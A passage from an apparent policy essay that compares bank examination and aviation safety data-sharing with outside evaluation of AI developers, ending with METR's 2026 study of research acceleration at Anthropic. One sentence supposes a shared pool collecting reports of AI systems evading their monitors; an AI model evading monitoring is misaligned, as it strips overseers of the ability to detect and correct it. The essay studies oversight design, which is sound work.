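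In banking, the data holder is the bank and the intermediary is a government agency. The agency is also the main relying party, because it acts on its own findings. Depositors and taxpayers rely on the agency too, but they see very little of what it finds.

### How resident examination works

Three federal agencies share the work of examining banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises banking groups and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises most of the other state-chartered banks.

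Federal law empowers the OCC's examiners to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its staff under oath. The other agencies have similar powers. Corruptly obstructing an examination carries up to five years in prison, and falsifying a bank's books to deceive an examiner carries up to 30.

The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each banking group with assets of $100 billion or more. The team meets managers regularly, in some cases weekly, and reads the bank's internal risk reports. It also separately examines particular subjects, such as whether the bank could survive a sudden withdrawal of deposits. In some of these examinations, examiners ask several banks the same questions and compare the answers, so they can notice when one bank's assumptions are much more optimistic than its rivals'. An evaluator with access to only one AI developer could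 not make this comparison.

Much of examiners' evidence still comes from the bank's own reports and internal auditors. Examiners can check it against loan files, market prices and other banks' records, but they do not reconstruct the bank's accounts.

Once a year the agency rates the bank. The oldest scale, known as CAMELS, runs from 1 (best) to 5 and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums and block mergers. If examiners find a weakness, they have a series of increasingly severe measures:

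| Measure | Effect | Normally public? |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | The bank must correct a stated weakness | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | The bank must treat the correction as urgent | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank's directors commit themselves in writing to a list of changes | No |
| Formal enforcement order | The agency can fine the bank, limit its business or remove its managers | Yes |
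| Closure | The authorities shut the bank and the FDIC takes it over | Yes |

These powers can be very costly to a bank. Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and in 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its existing size of about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Federal Reserve did not lift the limit until June 2025.

Banks indirectly pay for most of this supervision. The OCC charges fees to the banks it supervises, and the FDIC uses deposit insurance premiums. The Federal Reserve pays from its own income, mainly interest on bonds. It also collects fees from the largest banking groups, but passes them to the Treasury. A bank cannot withhold its fee to punish a strict examiner, but it can sometimes switch regulators by changing its charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had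 a reputation for leniency. That office received up to 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. Congress then abolished the office. Compulsory fees had not fully removed the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat, because the firms that paid the most could still leave.

### Who owns the findings

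Examination reports, ratings and accompanying letters are "confidential supervisory information" and belong to the agency, even when the bank keeps a copy. The bank may show them to its directors, its staff and, under certain conditions, its lawyers and auditors, but it may not publish them, even to advertise an excellent rating. The bank still owns its ordinary business records. If a loan portfolio is failing, the bank may have to tell investors, but without mentioning that an examiner pointed it out.

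Examiners are bound to secrecy, and one who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers can go to prison for up to a year. The Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports, so journalists and competitors cannot use it to obtain them.

A company that shows its lawyer's memo to an outsider normally risks losing the right to keep the memo out of court. Since 2006, under federal law, giving a document to a banking agency during supervision does not waive this right against anyone else. If a bank's lawyers conclude that one of its mortgages probably breaks consumer law, the bank can show their memo to its examiner, and customers who later sue the bank still cannot demand it. No equivalent statute covers METR, so an AI developer's lawyers have a reason to keep such memos from it.

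Unlike the Census Bureau's promise, this secrecy does not stop the examiner from using a bank's answers against it. But the bank has little choice about answering, and secrecy encourages candour by keeping its admissions from starting a run by depositors or becoming evidence in a lawsuit.

The same secrecy hides the examiner's performance. Outsiders cannot tell a bank with no problems from one whose examiner has missed them or has raised them for years without pressing the bank hard enough to fix them. The main exception is that the agency's inspector general must publish a review when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund enough. There is no comparable public record for banks that examiners rescued in time or that survived bad supervision by luck.

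### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong in its supervision of Wall Street. Beim could interview anyone, as long as the results stayed secret.

Beim's 27-page report of September 2009 described examiners who feared contradicting their superiors, and managers who watered down findings through consensus and layers of vetting. Some staff thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" (Common Dreams, *Inside New York Fed*, 2014). One supervisor told Beim's team of seeing capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, set in "within three weeks on the job" (CU Times, *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis*, 2014). Beim advised the New York Fed to hire experts who were unafraid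 to speak up, and to encourage them to do so (PropertyCasualty360, *Inside the New York Fed*, 2014). The report became public in 2011 through the official inquiry into the financial crisis.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, was one of the experts the New York Fed hired afterwards. It assigned her to the investment bank Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and dismissed her seven months later. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in September 2014.

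In one recording, examiners discuss a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalised. The examiners' senior supervisor at Goldman called it "legal but shady". After a meeting with Goldman, a colleague suggested assuring it that the examiners' questions were not necessarily criticism, so as not to discourage it from disclosing such deals in future. The examiners wanted Goldman's goodwill even though it was legally obliged to give them what they asked for, and an evaluator whose access is voluntary has a stronger reason to seek it.

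The New York Fed rejected the allegations and said it had fired Segarra for poor performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. The recordings cover one team over a few months, and were made by one party to the dispute. They are more persuasive alongside Beim's interviews, which found much the same culture two years before Segarra arrived. Hockett (2014), a law professor who had recently worked in the New York Fed's legal department, told a Senate hearing that November that the reports suggested possible shortcomings in how the reforms recommended by experts were carried out. Dudley told the senators that an examiner was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat.

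The Federal Reserve reviewed whether dissenting views reached decision-makers. In 2016 its inspector general found that employees' willingness to share their views still varied among the regional reserve banks.

### Rotation and limits on new jobs

Regulators commonly move the lead examiner at a large bank to another bank after about five years, so that friendships and loyalties have less time to form. But the new examiner must learn the bank from the beginning, and may depend more on its managers for explanations if the bank is complicated.

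Limits on examiners' later employment date from a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington, which had concealed accounts held by the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. The OCC's lead examiner at Riggs took a senior job there in 2002. Congress responded in 2004 by barring senior examiners, for a year after they leave their agency, from working for any bank they had examined for at least two months of their final year. Violators face a fine of up to $250,000 or a ban from the industry. The Federal Reserve extended the restriction to more of its examiners in 2016.

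The rule does not stop an examiner from joining a different bank and using old contacts there. Rohit Bansal left the New York Fed in 2014 for Goldman, where he advised a regional bank he had once supervised. A former colleague at the New York Fed passed him confidential documents. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid New York State $50 million and the Federal Reserve $36.3 million. As in KPMG's theft of inspection lists, the confidential information leaked through a former employee who had changed jobs.

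### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of many technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and its managers expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March. California's state regulator closed the bank that day.

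The Federal Reserve (2023) released more than two dozen confidential documents in its review that April, giving the public a rare inside look at supervision. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, three times the average for its peers.

Examiners had seen a good deal of the trouble. But from 2017 to 2021 they rated the bank's management satisfactory and its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) strong, even as its assets grew from $71 billion to $211 billion in the last two of those years. A new team took over in 2021 because the bank had passed the $100 billion threshold. The Federal Reserve describes what followed:

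- **November 2021:** the team issued six findings on liquidity. It considered rating the bank's governance deficient but decided that it lacked enough support, since the previous team had given a satisfactory rating only months before.
- **May 2022:** it issued three urgent findings, on the board of directors, risk management and internal audit.
- **August 2022:** it finally issued the deficient rating, which was supposed to lead to a memorandum of understanding.
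- **December 2022:** it warned senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. Customers had already withdrawn $49 billion that year.
- **March 2023:** the memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed.

Supervisors noticed deficiencies in how the bank managed interest rate risk, the risk that contributed most to its failure, in three successive annual examinations but issued no finding until November 2022. According to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports*, the bank also had no chief risk officer from April 2022, and supervisors chose not to cite it for this because it was looking for one.

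The reasons for the delay are disputed. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* blames supervision that was "too deliberative", with staff continuing to gather evidence while they sought consensus. It also blames policy after 2018, when leaders wanted to reduce the burden on banks and staff felt they had to meet a higher standard of proof. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) rejected this diagnosis, arguing that supervisors were assertive enough but focused on the bank's internal processes instead of the risks that destroyed it.

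The list of findings partly supports the witness. About half of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or outside vendors, and only one concerned interest rates. Supervisors issued 54 findings from 2019 onwards, so they were willing to write to the bank. But the choice of subjects does not explain why the deficient rating took nine months, or why the memorandum was still unfinished seven months later. The Federal Reserve's own account also calls for caution, because Michael Barr, who led the review, had become head of supervision only in July 2022, and the earlier policy it blamed was that of his predecessors.

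The officials who oversaw the examiners did not notice the problem either. Staff at the Federal Reserve's headquarters grade the regional reserve banks' supervision each year, and for 2022 they gave the San Francisco Fed's programme for large banks the top grade, "Strong". Some of these staff also helped supervise the banks, so they were partly grading their own work.

Better access for examiners would probably not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. They already had the bank's figures and had documented the danger by December 2022. An evaluator inside an AI company could likewise collect the right evidence and then spend months getting colleagues to agree on what to conclude from it.

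### Supervision in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the agencies have moved closer to the House witness's view. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. It also planned to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. The OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting formal criticism largely to practices that break the law or could cause material financial harm.

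In November 2025 the Federal Reserve also changed its ratings so that a large banking group with one deficient component could still count as "well managed". Silicon Valley Bank's parent had only one deficient component in August 2022, so it would have qualified.

AI has complicated this change of direction. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks so that the banks could fix weaknesses exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to unnamed sources cited in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the higher bar for criticism, arguing that it could hinder oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Many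 of the findings that looked like a distraction at Silicon Valley Bank concerned computer security, which matters more when AI can find a bank's weak spots. Rules on which risks examiners should treat as material can go out of date, perhaps faster at an AI company than at a bank.

### Access that the bank cannot withdraw

Despite these failures, a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, because their right to examine it comes from statute. It can appeal against a rating, lobby Congress or look for another regulator. When Amodei published his plan, Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, contrasted his evaluators, who could only investigate and report, with bank supervisors, who can stop an activity, limit growth, force out managers or even close the bank. She argued that evaluators resemble an internal compliance department if the AI company picks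 them, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions (凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) relays the interview from CNBC). Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, likewise objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

Hill also acknowledged that bank supervision is expensive and that large firms can absorb the cost more easily than small competitors, so a similar regime for AI could entrench the leading developers.

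*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for AI legislation. A statute could give these evaluators a right to enter without a developer's consent. Congress would still have to decide whether they could order a developer to change course, and who would check that they used that power in time.

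## Airline safety data held by NASA and MITRE

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can fine an airline, ground its planes or suspend a pilot's licence. These powers give pilots a reason to hide their mistakes, and a misheard instruction that ended harmlessly may be known only to the crew. The FAA therefore pays two outside organisations to collect information that people would be slow to give it directly. NASA has taken reports from individuals since 1976. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, has pooled airlines' records since 2007.

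### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

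According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA wanted a system for sharing such warnings but recognised that pilots would not trust one run by the agency that punished them. NASA had experts on human error and no power to penalise anyone. It opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976.

When a pilot reports an incident to NASA, such as climbing past an assigned altitude, an analyst checks the report for urgent hazards and removes anything that could identify the pilot. NASA date-stamps the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. Analysts combine reports of the same event, and many of the anonymised accounts go into a public, searchable database. If a report points to a hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the organisation responsible for fixing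 it.

FAA rules bar the agency from using the report itself against the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake from radar or a controller, it can still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, did not act deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. The stamped slip is the pilot's proof of having reported. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report, unlike firms answering a census form.

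The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that show a pilot is unqualified. NASA leaves the names on reports of crimes and accidents. It sends the crime reports to the Justice Department and the accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. More than half of those came from airline and air taxi pilots, and only 266 came from controllers. NASA has received over 2.3 million reports in all and has sent over 8,150 alerts since 1976, or about one for every 280 reports.

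NASA does not verify reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), according to *ASRS Database Online*. They may contain errors, such as a pilot wrongly blaming a controller. NASA passes information to authorities who can investigate and decide whether to act. Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports on a hazard is a poor guide to how common it is. NASA says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

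### The airlines' pool

In 2007 the FAA and the aviation industry set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to answer safety questions that an airline can't answer from its own data. Pilots can report only what they notice, but airliners also record their speed, position and alarms. An airline that analyses these recordings may find that its planes often approach a certain runway too fast. It can't tell from them whether other airlines have the same problem.

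Airlines send MITRE flight recorder data and their employees' safety reports. Each airline still owns its data, and no other participant can look at it directly. MITRE removes identifying details and adds government data such as radar tracks and weather. Since 2015 participants have also let MITRE link the records of a single flight, so an analyst can read a pilot's account of a bad landing alongside the plane's speed and the wind.

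According to ASIAS, a joint board of government and industry representatives has authorised the studies, and members receive the pooled results. Airlines can also compare themselves privately with the average. For example, an airline with six unstable approaches per thousand landings might learn that the average is three, without learning which competitors do better. In 2024 the programme became part of a wider government and industry body, the United States Aerospace Safety Team.

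ASIAS's *About* promises that the programme will not use the data punitively. This resembles the functional separation that protects census answers, but it rests largely on signed agreements rather than a criminal statute. According to NBAA's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), the FAA funds the programme and MITRE acts as the trusted third party for operators worried about privacy.

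Seven airlines joined ASIAS at the start. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, 15 helicopter organisations and over 150 organisations from private and business flying, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). It could draw on recorder data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million.

### A changed approach at Denver

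Planes landing on two parallel runways at Denver used to come close enough to set off each other's collision alarms. ASIAS analysed the risk for a team from the FAA and the industry, and in 2022 Denver adopted a new approach to one of the runways, angled three degrees away from the other. The programme history in ASIAS's *About* describes this as the culmination of a decade of work. The pooled data evidently influenced a decision before anyone died, but measuring the benefit would require counting alarms before and after the change.

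ASIAS deserves less credit for the broader improvement in airline safety, because it was just starting in autumn 2007, when a joint government and industry team reported that the rate of fatal airline accidents had fallen by 83%.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet that PSA Airlines was flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, near Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on board died. The jet was about to land, and the helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the river. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the jet's approach path.

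In the following days and weeks, ASIAS gave investigators a count of earlier encounters near the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

The larger number is less alarming than it seems, because it includes encounters in which helicopter pilots may have been keeping clear of planes by sight, which controllers there routinely allowed. The FAA also had no standard definition of a close encounter, so it had no good way to compare Washington with other airports. Price (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that ASIAS's first estimates conflicted with later ones. But 85 very close encounters with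 arriving planes in just over three years should have prompted someone to look at the route.

The NTSB traced who had which records:

| Organisation | Records it had or could get | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's air traffic organisation | Radar tracks, controllers' reports, some pilots' reports and alarms | Did not recognise the collision risk in them |
| ASIAS | Pilots' and controllers' reports, collision alarms, radar measurements of distance | Found some risk farther from the airport, but did not actively monitor the distances |
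| PSA Airlines | Its own reports and recordings, and pooled ASIAS results three to six months late | Found no heightened risk of hitting a helicopter; lacked the radar measurements |
| US Army | Mishap and near-miss reports, none of them about this area | Did not monitor its helicopters' flight data or take part in ASIAS |

The pool lacked the military's data, which mattered most because military helicopters made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the collision. On the stretch of Route 4 where the aircraft collided, about half of all helicopter flights went above the height limit at least once. The Army did not know this. Defence Department policy required it to have a flight data monitoring programme, but nobody had funded one.

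ASIAS had looked for collision risks mainly by tracking the alarms that tell pilots to climb or descend. The equipment suppresses these alarms below 900 feet during descent to avoid false ones, and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet. A milder warning still works at that height, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record it. Benchmarks built on a poor measure can hide a danger from every member of a pool at once. Washington would have looked reassuring in a comparison of airports by alarm rate, with 13.9 alarms per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7.

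### Who could have acted

Only the FAA could move the helicopter route. After a near collision in 2013, a group that included controllers from the airport's tower proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The group also proposed marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because that term applied to movements on the ground. The FAA also had an automated system for flagging risky encounters. From June 2022 to May 2025, it flagged 874 near the airport. Reviewers, who focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule, classed none of them as a near collision.

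The NTSB concluded that limited access to data had hindered the industry and the government, and that the FAA had been made aware of the risk and had missed several chances to identify it. The second finding seems more serious. The FAA could already see most of the records, so better sharing would not have been enough unless it also changed how the FAA responded. Still, other parties might have pressed the FAA or protected themselves if they had known more. One helicopter operator changed its procedures when it learned that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' alarms.

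Three of the NTSB's 33 recommendations to the FAA deal directly with sharing data:

- Define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where they happen.
- Promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision or alarm, while the records still exist.
- Include outside parties in data sharing at every air traffic control facility, guided by an audit from the Transportation Department's inspector general.

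It also told the Army to start monitoring its helicopters' flight data and to find out why its pilots seldom filed safety reports.

The public database would do little to discourage candid reporting, because the radar data come from the government's own equipment rather than from voluntary reports. Notifying the other operator is harder within a pool like ASIAS, which removes identities, so the FAA would need to handle notifications separately.

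In September 2026 the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One dispute is over equipment that would show pilots nearby traffic. In November a National Academies committee found that the FAA had not consistently used the safety information it had, either to spot new hazards or to check whether its fixes worked (Ryan, 2026, *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

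### Candour without proof or a duty to act

Pilots filed 16,116 reports about the Washington airport through their airlines' programmes between February 2020 and October 2024, which suggests that protection from punishment encourages people to speak. But only 85 reports described close calls with helicopters, or about 18 a year. Radar data for 2018 to early 2025 show that helicopters on just two routes came within 500 feet of airliners about 67 times a year. The gap shows how much a voluntary system can miss, but it does not prove that anyone concealed anything, because the periods differ and pilots may not have noticed the other aircraft or may have had it safely in sight.

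Some people also had reasons to stay silent that federal promises did not remove. A former air traffic specialist told investigators that managers at the tower often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad". Airline programmes reject staff reports that contain deliberate falsehoods, but only when someone detects the falsehood. Recorder data are harder to fabricate than a staff report, though an airline could still distort the average by leaving out some flights.

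A similar pool for AI developers might collect candid reports of AI systems evading their monitors. But like the census research centers, it could not be used to verify a named company's claim about its own research speed. A handful of developers would also be harder to keep anonymous than 45 airlines.

NASA and MITRE are independent of the airlines, but the FAA pays for both systems. MITRE also helped the FAA develop the automated system that flagged the 874 encounters. These ties to the FAA did little harm while the hazards came from crews and airlines. But the hazard near Washington was a route that the FAA itself had drawn, and neither NASA nor MITRE could order the FAA to change it.

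Under a 2012 agreement, even the NTSB needs the ASIAS board's approval both to obtain the pool's data and to publish them, and it may ask only about specific accidents involving US airlines. These limits reassure contributors, but they leave investigators dependent on the pool's members before a crash and, to some extent, after one.

The NTSB cannot compel the FAA to act either, but the law requires the Transportation Department to answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB then publishes its assessment of the reply. No comparable law covers ASIAS's findings. If the FAA had been required to respond to them publicly, it would have had to explain why Route 4 should stay where it was, and no airline would have had to reveal its data.

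## METR's 2026 study of research speed at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team from METR studied Anthropic's internal records to find out how much faster the company was improving its models, and how much of the gain came from AI. No law required Anthropic to let the team in. The study is the closest existing test of an intermediary for AI research data. METR published it on 5 November, concluding that progress was probably about twice as fast as before and that AI was by then the main reason. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so readers had to decide how far to trust that conclusion without seeing it.

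### What METR could examine

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study over the eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which also includes measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

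Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most of its employees. These dates matter because a model can help with research for months before its public release, and some models are never released. If a company started holding its models back for longer, a graph based on release dates would show a slowdown that had not happened.

Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But a developer that can cancel part of an examination, which a bank cannot do, could use that power whenever a question became awkward.

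METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Lorica lists the lack of unrestricted access to these models as a limitation of the study, but METR evidently did not ask for it. Without access, METR had to take the models' benchmark scores from Anthropic and could not check them itself, whereas the engineering colleges in Gujarat could return to a factory and measure its pollution again.

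Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR criticised the redactions, but it acknowledged that doing so might affect its future access to AI companies, so it was not fully independent even without payment.

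### Twice as fast, within wide limits

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from an index called AECI. This is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark becomes useless for measuring progress once models get nearly every question right, so an index that draws on both easy and hard ones can follow progress for longer. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

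acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ index points gained per year before

The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR's main estimate of 1.9 therefore implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. Other calculations give different answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
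|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions in the same analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's figure in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model | About 1.7 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 "not surprising" |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models are approaching perfect scores.

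METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when other developers' models were included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's published 1.7 mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Globaia. Those models continue the faster trend, which makes it hard to argue that Mythos was a single large jump after which progress returned to its old pace. The released models alone would leave that argument open. When dprkay redrew the graph in several ways, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. That would still be a considerable acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's main estimate.

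No outsider has measured the most informative points on the graph. If Anthropic had tested its newest models under more generous conditions than its old ones, such as allowing more attempts, METR might not have noticed from the scores. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but repeating a small sample of the tests would have reduced the doubt.

The baseline is another difficulty. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic may have been relatively slow for part of that time. If so, a return to its normal pace would look like acceleration.

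Most of the team, but not all, settled on a doubling after considering evidence beyond the index, much of which Anthropic later redacted. This conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR was uncertain how far the gains extend to other work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

### How much of the increase came from AI

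METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Earlier outside analysts could not rule this out because they had no reliable compute figures. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase.

The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the answer. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both accounts could be accurate for the researchers' own teams. Staff also described "signs of life" from AI working alone on model training, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of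 that work without people.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's estimates imply a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. The exact figure depends on how one divides the doubling in speed between AI and other causes. If the causes add together and AI contributed 80% of the added speed, AI alone would make the pace 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 times the old one. If the causes multiply each other, the figure would be 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

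#### The dispute over research compute

Three weeks after METR's report, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that AI's share was below half. The argument concerns the compute that researchers use to test ideas. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing them, and this extra compute speeds up progress too. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

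software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles useful research labour and research compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI's share is lower still if new employees supplied some of the extra labour.

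Whether this contradicts METR depends partly on how indirect causes are counted. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made it worth buying, AI was an indirect cause of the whole gain. But the distinction matters for policy because, if Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would slow progress much more, as Tadepalli also concludes.

Records of how Anthropic divided its compute over time would help settle the matter, since the argument assumes that research compute grew in step with AI's help. METR saw figures for training compute in each area of research and may already have allowed for this effect. Readers cannot tell, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

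#### The twelvefold polls

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their work. The October average was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, and because people who enjoy working with AI may be more likely to vote. Even if individuals did work 12 times faster, the company as a whole might have sped up much less.

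Cotra nonetheless finds the number plausible, by working backwards from METR's doubling:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't grow faster, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
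3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at roughly ten times.

The result is close to the poll's average, but it could vary considerably under different assumptions. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, the second step gives about 3.5 to 7.4 times instead of four to nine. If research compute has grown as Tadepalli supposes, the gain in labour needed is even smaller. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, so its match with the poll is weak support for either number.

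### What access added to two risk reports

In May 2026, before this study, METR published a less intensive review of Anthropic's February risk report. The report concluded that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR would probably have rejected that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence persuaded METR to accept it, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

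METR found faults in the staff survey and also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI will greatly speed up AI research before it can do all of that research. It advised Anthropic to improve the survey and to report other measures that would give earlier warning. It also issued a second version of the review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. An outsider could therefore influence the text of a risk report without having power over the company.

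The February report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work with the company, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers could still follow most of METR's objections because they concerned the argument and the survey. For example, METR objected to counting a missing survey answer as a "no".

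Readers who had only the public version of the August report could not see its more important problem. Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa recounts. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

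The public sentence was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure was probably lower than its estimate. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and readers told only that the answer was below 2 would not have known how close it might be to the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

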